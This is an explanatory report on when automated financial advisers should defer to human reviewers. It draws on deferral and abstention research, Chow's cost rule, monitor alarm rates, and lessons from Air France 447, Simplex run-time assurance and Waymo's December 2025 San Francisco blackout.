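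A firm can run a simpler version of this test by changing one fact at a time. It might take 1,000 profiles, shorten the time horizon from 30 years to three, and count how many recommendations change. The same method can find facts that affect the advice when they shouldn't. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests and found that GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks to men. This effect accounted for about a third of the gender gap in recommended stock holdings, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

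### Written and coded deferral rules

If a firm instructs a language model to defer difficult cases to a reviewer, the model determines both which cases count as difficult and what information it gives the reviewer. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, who work at Santander's AI laboratory, compared this approach with rules enforced by code. They used 300 cases in each of four conditions: normal cases, higher risk scores, missing information and cases close to the rules' limits.

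In the written version, Llama received a policy and chose to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. In the coded version, software decided some cases without the model. For example, it deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15 and escalated any transaction over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. The software also rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive.

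The researchers scored each deferral from 0 to 1 on whether it gave specific details, explained why they prevented a decision, and stated what would resolve the case. They classed a deferral as uninformative if its score for details or for explanation was below 0.3. One of the model's deferrals was a request for "further review due to the complexity of the situation" that named no missing fact. It scored 0.25 for details, so it counted as uninformative. A coded deferral gave the completeness score of 0.112 and the required minimum of 0.15. It stated that further documentation could resolve the case but did not specify which documents.

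In normal conditions, the share of deferrals that were uninformative fell from 27.3% with the written policy to 7.4% with the coded rules. The researchers gave every deferral produced by a coded rule a perfect score, reasoning that its template always includes the relevant figures. The model's own explanations did not improve, and about 41% of the deferrals it wrote in the coded version were uninformative. These figures imply that the coded rules produced roughly four in five deferrals in that version.

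The fall in the rate of uninformative deferrals was not statistically significant in normal conditions (adjusted p = 0.16) because the model deferred few cases under the written policy. A rate of 27.3% could mean as few as three uninformative deferrals out of 11. The evidence is stronger for cases with missing information, where the rate fell from 45.3% to 8.8% (p = 0.004).

With the coded limits, overall accuracy rose from 42% to 91% in normal conditions. This probably exaggerates their benefit, because the researchers set the correct answers with rules that used the same risk scores and warning flags. When information was missing, accuracy was only 39% even with the limits, so informative deferrals don't guarantee good decisions.

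The model was also still sensitive to wording under the coded rules. Reordering the facts and softening the language changed the decision in 26% of cases, compared with 33% under the written policy. The experiment supports coding clear limits into an automated adviser, such as deferring any client with no recorded income. It provides little evidence that the model would handle the remaining cases reliably.

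### Certified abstention

Abstention means declining to answer. A firm can make a model abstain whenever its estimated risk of error is above a threshold, and certified abstention chooses that threshold with a statistical guarantee. If r is the estimated risk for a case and τ is the threshold, the aim is

P(answer is wrong | r ≤ τ) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the model answers. In Saeed and colleagues' method, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%.

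The method needs cases with known answers, which it divides into two halves. It trains the risk estimate and proposes thresholds on the first half, then tests those thresholds on the second half, from strictest to loosest. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases the model would answer and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed.

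Suppose α is 10% and the model would answer 200 of the test cases. With 14 errors, the observed error rate is 7% and the upper limit is just under 10%, so the threshold passes, but one more error would make it fail. If α were 5%, the threshold would pass with at most five errors in the same 200 cases.

The guarantee assumes, as plain conformal prediction does, that new cases are exchangeable with the test cases. It can cover several known situations if the firm has labelled cases from each, but it doesn't cover a new kind of client or market. Saeed and colleagues therefore measured how often the error rate exceeded 10% on nine kinds of changed data. They repeated each test with three training runs, giving 27 results per model.

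| Method | Smaller model: results over 10% | Cases answered | Larger model: results over 10% | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned risk estimate, certified | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |

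The learned risk estimate combines several signs of uncertainty, including the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. It kept errors within the target more often than the highest probability alone did, though the difference was small for the larger model. The full system also used distance from known inputs to choose between thresholds, but this made little difference. Conformal prediction sets had more failures, partly because they guarantee how often the set of options contains the right one rather than that errors stay within the target.

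At a stricter target of 5%, the full system answered none of the changed cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. Even at 10%, it answered no bank-customer messages or financial-news items in a separate test on simulated streams of cases. Sending all those cases to people is safe, but a firm would gain nothing from the model. Both models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, are also far smaller than those behind commercial advisers.

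The method was also weak when none of the available options was right. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from some questions, the full system abstained on only about 40% of them. An adviser faces the same problem when a client needs something outside its product list. The 24-year-old with the settlement, for example, may need a lawyer to set up a trust before she needs a portfolio. A firm should include "none of these" among the options and test whether the model chooses it when no other option is right.

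Some changes are visible only across many cases. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each answer was the correct one, monitors based on confidence or distance almost never raised an alarm, because each case still looked normal. A test that compared the recent mix of answers with the usual mix detected the change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 cases. The false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, respectively. An adviser could use such a test to detect a sudden rise in recommendations to sell. An alarm would give the firm a reason to find out why so many clients were getting the same answer, but it would not show that the advice was wrong, since the models' accuracy did not fall in these tests.

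## Deciding which cases go to a person

Whether a person should check an automated adviser's recommendation depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm it would do if it were wrong, what the check costs and how often reviewers make mistakes. A monitor's score, such as an estimated 7% chance that the recommendation is wrong, covers only the first of these factors.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. Such a system should decline when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. For an adviser that can send a case to a reviewer, this means deferring when

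p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong recommendation and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs $25 and a wrong recommendation costs $400, the threshold is 6.25%. At a 7% chance of error, acting automatically costs $28 on average, so a review saves $3.

This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong at a rate e, and their mistakes cost as much as the software's, the threshold becomes

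p > c / L + e

If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, the threshold rises to 8.25%, and the 7% case no longer goes to a person. Reviewers may also get worse as the day goes on, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models their accuracy as varying with the work they have already done. If exhausted reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, the threshold would be 16.25%.

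Some errors cost more than others, so one threshold rarely suits every recommendation. Putting 80% of a house deposit into stocks might cost a client $5,000, which gives a threshold of 2.5%. Investing a small deposit a little too cautiously might cost $50, which gives a threshold of 52%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold, so its estimate of p doesn't need to be exact. With a threshold of 8.25%, confusing 1% with 4% does no harm, because the adviser acts in both cases. But a consistent bias does harm, because if the true chance of error is always twice the estimate, the adviser will act on cases with a risk of up to 16.5%.

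### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A firm can check whether its confidence scores separate good recommendations from bad ones by drawing a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the software handles itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw the curve, the firm sorts cases with known answers by confidence score, highest first, and calculates the risk at each level of coverage.

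The table gives five points on the curve for 1,000 invented recommendations. The total cost uses the same $25 and $400 figures and assumes reviewers make no mistakes.

| Coverage | Errors among automated cases | Risk | Error rate in the cases just added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 500 | 1% | 1% | $14,500 |
| 70% | 14 of 700 | 2% | 4.5% | $13,100 |
| 80% | 24 of 800 | 3% | 10% | $14,600 |
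| 90% | 45 of 900 | 5% | 21% | $20,500 |
| 100% | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 35% | $32,000 |

Of these five points, 70% coverage is the cheapest. Chow's rule also selects 70%, because the cases added between 50% and 70% have an error rate below 6.25% and those added between 70% and 80% have one above it. A firm could easily make the mistake of comparing the 6.25% threshold with the overall risk, which is only 5% at 90% coverage. Stopping there costs $7,400 more than stopping at 70%.

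A useful curve stays low and then rises steeply at the right, because most of the errors are among the least confident cases. If the curve is flat, choosing cases for review by confidence is no better than choosing them at random. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling results from models with differently scaled confidence can change this area appreciably. The firm should therefore draw a separate curve for each version of its model.

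A curve of error against coverage measured in calm conditions may not hold in a shock. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below the best achievable as the test data moved away from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in models that classify satellite images. The area under a model's curve exceeded the smallest possible area by 0.038 on clean data and by 0.187 on shifted data. The models made their new errors with high confidence, so deferring the least confident cases did not remove them.

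### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses one error rate for all reviews, but reviewers are better at some cases than at others. In learning to defer, a model is trained on past decisions to predict who will decide each case better. It sends the case x to a reviewer when

P(reviewer is right | x) > P(software is right | x)

Suppose the software has a 60% chance of giving suitable advice to the 24-year-old with the settlement, and an experienced adviser has a 90% chance. Her case should go to the adviser. If the question is whether stocks will rise tomorrow, the software might have a 52% chance of being right and the adviser 51%. A rule based only on the software's confidence would send this case to the adviser too, even though the adviser is no more likely to be right.

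The training data are hard to get. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects that the method needs a human decision on every training case, while a fraud team mostly reviews cases where the software has low confidence. The data remain incomplete after launch, because a firm may learn whether a recommendation was right only if someone reviews it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that if the software happens to do well on the first few cases of some kind, the system can stop deferring that kind of case and never collect the reviews that would correct its estimate of the software's accuracy. Their method assumes low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. A firm could also have people review a random sample of the cases the software handled itself.

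In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) reduced the data required to one reviewer's decision per case. Their method uses a single model to learn the strengths of the whole team. They tested it on alerts from a dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the nine fraud analysts were also simulated, with error rates that followed a formula.

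Alves and colleagues also warn against training the software and the deferral rule together. Joint training makes the software specialise in the cases it is likely to keep and get worse at those it is likely to pass on. If reviewers become unavailable, as they might in a crash, the software has to decide the cases it handles worst.

### Cases unlike the training data

A deferral rule trained on past cases can fail on unfamiliar ones. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this on a dataset of 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They compared two learned-deferral methods with five that defer when the model's estimated uncertainty is above a threshold. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it defers more.

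Even on familiar images, the learned methods stopped working well once they deferred more than about 15% of cases in one version and 40% in the other. One had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting also greatly changed the number of deferrals.

The researchers then added blur or random noise to the images. Blur did little damage, but on noisy images accuracy fell whenever the short-cut method deferred more, which means it was deferring the wrong cases. The best uncertainty method, SWAG, continued to work. It compares the answers of several versions of a model sampled from around the end of its training. Another uncertainty method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, failed even on familiar images. None of the models classified photographs from a camera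 absent from the training data well enough for a meaningful test of deferral. The study supports using a simple uncertainty threshold before a learned rule, but it covers only two learned methods and one main dataset.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tried a different safeguard. Their model used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They set the penalty at 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If reviewers are always right, a predicted safe day should go to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a predicted warm day when it is above 33%.

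Their system estimates the chance of error from six kinds of signal, then checks how far the day's inputs are from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance. If the distance is greater than for 95% of the training days, the system raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50%:

adjusted risk = max(estimated risk, 0.5)

With perfect reviewers, this sends every unfamiliar case to a person whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review.

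On familiar data, Chow's rule, which uses only the model's confidence, had a lower cost per day (0.416) than the new system with its extra signals (0.567). The new system was slightly better at ranking days by their chance of error (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869), but it sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. One difficulty was estimating risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples.

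When Yu and colleagues applied the same model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Its confidence was a poor indicator of these errors, so Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to a person. The distance check flagged every day at every station. Assuming perfect reviewers with unlimited time, reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations.

That result depends on having unlimited reviewers. When the researchers fixed the share of days that people reviewed, the new system and Chow's rule performed almost identically, because a check that flags every day doesn't rank the days by priority. Review also raises accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. On familiar data, the model was right on 93% of the days it deferred. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time therefore lowered overall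 accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

### What may carry over to finance

The arithmetic of Chow's rule applies to any decision with known costs. The distance check should also be useful to an adviser, since it needs no outcomes and works from the first day of a shock. However, it will probably flag nearly all accounts or almost none, rather than select some for review. Market data are part of every account's inputs, so an unprecedented market could make all 100,000 accounts unfamiliar at once. The check would also miss a pure concept shift, as would any monitor that uses only inputs.

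Other parts are harder to transfer. The threshold for sending a case to a person depends on the error rates of both the software and the reviewers, and the firm has no reliable figure for either when competent advisers disagree about a portfolio.

Tests in finance have so far relied on simulation. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for studying deferral in fraud detection, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. In *FinAbstain*, Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026) propose a forecaster that could refer uncertain cases to an analyst, find more evidence or take a smaller position. It would require human review whenever its sources strongly contradicted each other, even if its overall uncertainty was low. They state that their results are invented numbers that illustrate the design. Neither study measured whether real reviewers improve an automated adviser's decisions during a market shock.

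### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate monitor is usually wrong when it signals a rare event. Suppose the invented adviser's rules fail on 5 of the 250 trading days in a year. A monitor catches 90% of the bad days and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. In an average year it produces

- 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 correct alarms
- 0.05 × 245 = 12.25 false alarms

Only 4.5 of the 16.75 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 49 times as many good days as bad ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%.

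The firm may still have good reason to act on the monitor despite the 27% figure. By the logic of Chow's rule, a pause is worthwhile on average if it prevents a loss about 3.7 times as large as the cost of pausing. A short delay to rebalancing might easily meet that condition, but a week-long halt to all trading might not.

Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their false alarms were unrelated. With two monitors as good as this one, 87% of joint alarms would be correct, although the firm would miss about one bad day a year instead of one every two years. But monitors of volatility and spreads often react to the same events, so the gain would be smaller.

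How often a monitor is right to pause trading also depends on how common bad days were during the test. About half of the pauses by the stock-ranking gate in *When Alpha Breaks* were correct, but the model was failing on a third of the days in the test. The gate caught 69% of those days and stopped trading on 36% of the good ones. If only 5 days in 250 were bad and both rates stayed the same, about 4% of its pauses would be correct.

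### When most accounts cross the threshold at once

On a normal day, perhaps 400 of the invented adviser's 100,000 accounts have a chance of error above 8.25%. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each case can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so they finish by the early afternoon. When volatility quadruples, 70,000 accounts cross the threshold in the same hour, because volatility affects every account's score. Reviewing them all would take 73 working days and cost $1.75 million.

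Chow's rule fails here because it treats each case in isolation. The $25 covers the reviewer's time but not the delay a review causes for the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues add this delay to the cost of a review, so the threshold rises as the backlog grows. If the full cost of one more review reached $100, the threshold with perfect reviewers would be 25% instead of 6.25%. They simulated this method using language models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and it generally worked much better than ignoring the queue, unless reviewers could clear each case immediately. But the simulations drew each case independently, so they did not include a shock that makes thousands of cases doubtful at once.

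A simpler remedy is to fix the number of reviews. The ten reviewers take the 960 cases with the highest chance of error, and the firm decides in advance whether the other 69,040 accounts trade or wait. Alves and colleagues set such a limit for each reviewer and assign a whole batch of cases together, such as a day's worth. They point out that if one analyst were better than the others at every case, a case-by-case rule would send everything to that analyst. Fixing the number of reviews keeps the work manageable, but the reviewers may spend the day on doubtful trades that hardly matter.

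Ranking cases by expected harm makes better use of the same reviewers. In its simplest form, the expected saving from a review is

p × L − (c + e × L)

For example, one client has a 30% chance of receiving a wrong $480 rebalancing trade, which would cost him $20. Another has a 10% chance of receiving wrong advice about a $200,000 pension transfer, which would cost her $8,000. Ranking by the chance of error puts the $480 trade first. But if a review costs $25 and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, reviewing that trade loses about $19 on average, while reviewing the pension transfer saves $615.

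Yu and colleagues prove that when reviews are limited, it is best to choose the cases where a review would save the most money, provided the risk estimates are right. Those estimates may be wrong in a shock, as the river stations showed. Ranking by dollars also favours wealthy clients. A firm could instead measure harm as a share of each client's savings, since losing $500 matters more to a client with $2,000 than to a wealthy one.

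### One decision for a group

If the same error could affect all the accounts, a person can check for it once. Suppose the rebalancing rule has a 10% chance of being wrong today, and each wrong trade would cost a client $20. The expected harm per account is $2, so under Chow's rule no account would get a $25 review. But across 100,000 accounts, the expected harm is $200,000. Having a senior manager examine the rule for an hour, at a cost of $1,000, is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.05%. Applying a threshold case by case can therefore lead to too few reviews as well as too many.

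The group decision needs its own evidence, because adding up the scores for individual cases may not reveal a shared failure. In *When Alpha Breaks*, the average uncertainty of the stocks' rankings was about the same during the model's poor period in 2024 (0.259) as at other times (0.271). For the invented adviser, current trading costs or the rule's recent results might be better evidence.

The same answer must also make sense for every account in a group. The firm could ask one question about all clients whose $480 purchases follow from the 60/40 rule, after removing anyone who has just lost a job, asked for a large withdrawal or reported an unusual need for the money. Reviewers could then rank the removed clients by expected harm.

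Grouping accounts under a single decision concentrates the reviewer's mistakes. Reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time would make about 2,000 mistakes if they judged 100,000 accounts separately. If one of them makes a single decision for all the accounts, there is a 98% chance of no mistakes and a 2% chance of 100,000. The average is the same, but the worst case is far more serious, which is a good reason to require a second person's approval for grouped decisions.

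## How aircraft and driverless cars handle conditions outside their design

One evening in December 2025, hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco came to traffic lights that were out, and many stopped to wait for advice from a small human team. An automated adviser would face a similar problem if 70,000 accounts crossed its review threshold in an hour. Engineers have dealt with the limits of automation for decades in aircraft and more recently in cars. Standards and accident reports from both fields describe several ways to handle conditions outside a system's design, and how some of them have failed.

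### Where a car can drive and how it stops

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It also defines the terms "operational design domain" and "minimal risk condition". The operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, and corresponds to an adviser's operating domain. It might cover motorways in dry weather, or every street in one city at up to 65 km/h. The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

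At level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so a taxi with nobody at the wheel needs at least level 4.

J3016 doesn't require the car to stop somewhere harmless. Depending on the failure, the car may pull off the road or stop in its lane. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard for the stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause.

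### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. While the system drives, it must keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, from signs such as eye movements or use of the controls.

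If the system can predict the end of its domain, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as road works, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car may start an automatic stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, generally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it can start the stop immediately. The driver can't reactivate the system until they have restarted the engine.

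At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. A system that has just detected a problem must therefore drive safely for about another half a kilometre. The timed takeover works only if the monitor signals while the system can still drive safely, and if the system can stop the car without the driver.

### Losing protections in steps

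An aircraft has no equivalent of the hard shoulder, so its designers have to keep it flying after a failure. On Airbus aircraft such as the A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. The rules by which they do this are called flight control laws, and the computers change from one law to another as equipment fails:

- **Normal law:** the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking too steeply, flying too fast or putting too much force on the airframe. A stall occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.
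- **Alternate law:** the computers still limit the force on the airframe, but they drop or weaken the other protections. The pilot can now stall the aircraft.
- **Direct law:** the control surfaces move in proportion to the sidestick, with no protections.

If the computers lose all power, a mechanical backup lets the pilots keep some control through the rudder and the tail's pitch trim while they try to restore the system.

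Each step removes functions that depend on equipment or data that may be faulty. For example, the computers can't reliably prevent a stall without accurate airspeed data. This is graceful degradation, but it leaves the pilots with less protection just when they have to do more of the flying.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The three airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The July 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, describes what followed.

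The aircraft was still flyable. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed gives pilots pitch and engine thrust settings to use, and crews on earlier flights had kept control after similar failures. But the pilot flying Air France 447 pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. The crew never carried out the procedure or recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

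The BEA found several reasons for the failed hand-off. The disconnection startled the crew, who had no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The cockpit displayed a series of failure messages, but none clearly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilots' displays, disappeared and reappeared several times and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

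The stall warning was also misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds early in the stall, but the computers treated the wing-angle measurements as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again. A pilot could easily mistake the silence for an improvement, when the monitor had only lost its input.

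Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the aircraft had stalled, a problem that had not existed when the pilots took over. They had been given control immediately, but without a clear explanation of what had failed.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance can avoid a last-second hand-off to a person by switching to another controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out an early version, the Simplex architecture, and explained it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In normal operation, the system runs on a controller that may be too complex to verify in full. An independent monitor checks whether the system is within safe limits. If the system is about to leave them, a switch gives control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified thoroughly. The standards body ASTM International has since published a standard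 practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, F3269.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose the complex controller drives a car and the backup can only brake in a straight line. The switch must happen before the distance to an obstacle falls below

v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the rate of braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that distance is 60 metres. The complex controller could be a neural network that nobody fully understands, and the car would still stop in time. But if ice halves the braking rate, the car needs 110 metres, and a monitor that still switches at 60 will cause a crash. The guarantee therefore depends on correct assumptions about the backup.

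In 2014, the US Air Force began fielding a system that keeps F-16 fighters from crashing into the ground. It continually predicts whether an automatic recovery would clear the ground. If the pilot has lost consciousness or become disoriented, the system waits until almost the last moment, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Waiting that long reduces false alarms, which would interrupt a pilot flying low on purpose.

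### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo was running a driverless taxi service there. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it.

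Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as the blackout continued, they sent more requests than the assistants could answer promptly, and some cars waited at intersections.

Most of the timeline below comes from three documents. Waymo (2026) answered questions from California's Public Utilities Commission. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covered the fire, police and emergency departments. The mayor's text messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

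| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars handle them without notable trouble, by the company's account. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
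| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes. |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a second fire and tell driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire truck. |
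| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars. |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear. |

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The authority appears to have counted each stop as a separate taxi. Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars stopped repeatedly. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

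Even 1,593 is an imperfect measure of the failure because, as Waymo points out, it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The city's measure undercounts the problems because busy staff recorded only some of them. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

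Calls to the hotline also had to wait in a queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo had some warning of this problem. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

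### Why the cars waited

At first, some experts suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith also suggested that the queue might have been poorly managed, or that the cars' software might have rejected the advice. Waymo's later account supports the queue explanation. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the checks had worked in smaller outages.

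A small rise in demand can make a queue grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a driverless-car company's remote assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 110, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car making a new request waits three minutes for an assistant. Waymo had only about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Its fleet across all cities had more than 2,500 cars.

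Waiting cars also block other cars, including other Waymos. Smith noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car on its own. The automated adviser in the last section had the same weakness when it applied Chow's rule to each account separately.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. William Riggs, an engineering professor, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the human check. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe, according to Cyprus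 Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Koopman's criticism is the best supported. By 5 pm, signals had been dark for up to five hours, a Waymo car had obstructed firefighters, and dispatchers had been calling the hotline for about two hours. Waymo told the city that it delayed the suspension to let passengers finish their trips, and that the power company had been too optimistic about when electricity would return. But most reports came after the suspension, because cars already on the road still had to get through the jams. Stopping new trips at 3 pm would probably have left far fewer cars to clear. Riggs's proposal might have worked too, but its safety depends on how often the human check had prevented mistakes.

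### What Waymo changed

Waymo adopted parts of both remedies. It added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark a whole region as having a blackout. Waymo says cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision by staff can therefore replace thousands of requests. Waymo also told the city that it had increased training for its hotline staff and begun sorting problems by urgency.

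Outsiders can't easily check how well these changes would work in another blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld its count of stopped cars as a trade secret. Waymo released the count three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

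The California DMV has since announced requirements of its own in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The regulator can also, in effect, narrow a company's operating domain by limiting its fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates.

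San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). In November 2026, several Waymo taxis stalled in heavy rain, and the company halted service for a day. The following week, it suspended service at 4 am on Monday, ahead of forecast storms and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping before the storm avoided the main problem of the blackout, when the cars were already in traffic by the time the company decided to remove them.

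### What an automated adviser can borrow

These standards and accident reports don't deal with financial advice. Their relevance to automated advisers is an inference from similarities in how the systems work, and no experiment described here tests it.

The stated operating domain is the idea that applies most directly to automated advisers. The invented adviser's firm could specify that its rebalancing rule works when the stock fund's spread is below 0.2%, prices are less than a minute old and the client's profile resembles those the firm has tested. Software can check each of these conditions before it sends an order. But some limits of a market domain are harder to observe than rain or a motorway exit. If bonds stop offsetting losses on stocks, for example, the firm may learn this only after months of results. Market shocks also come with less warning than storms, since a firm can prepare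 for a scheduled central-bank announcement but not for a tariff rumour.

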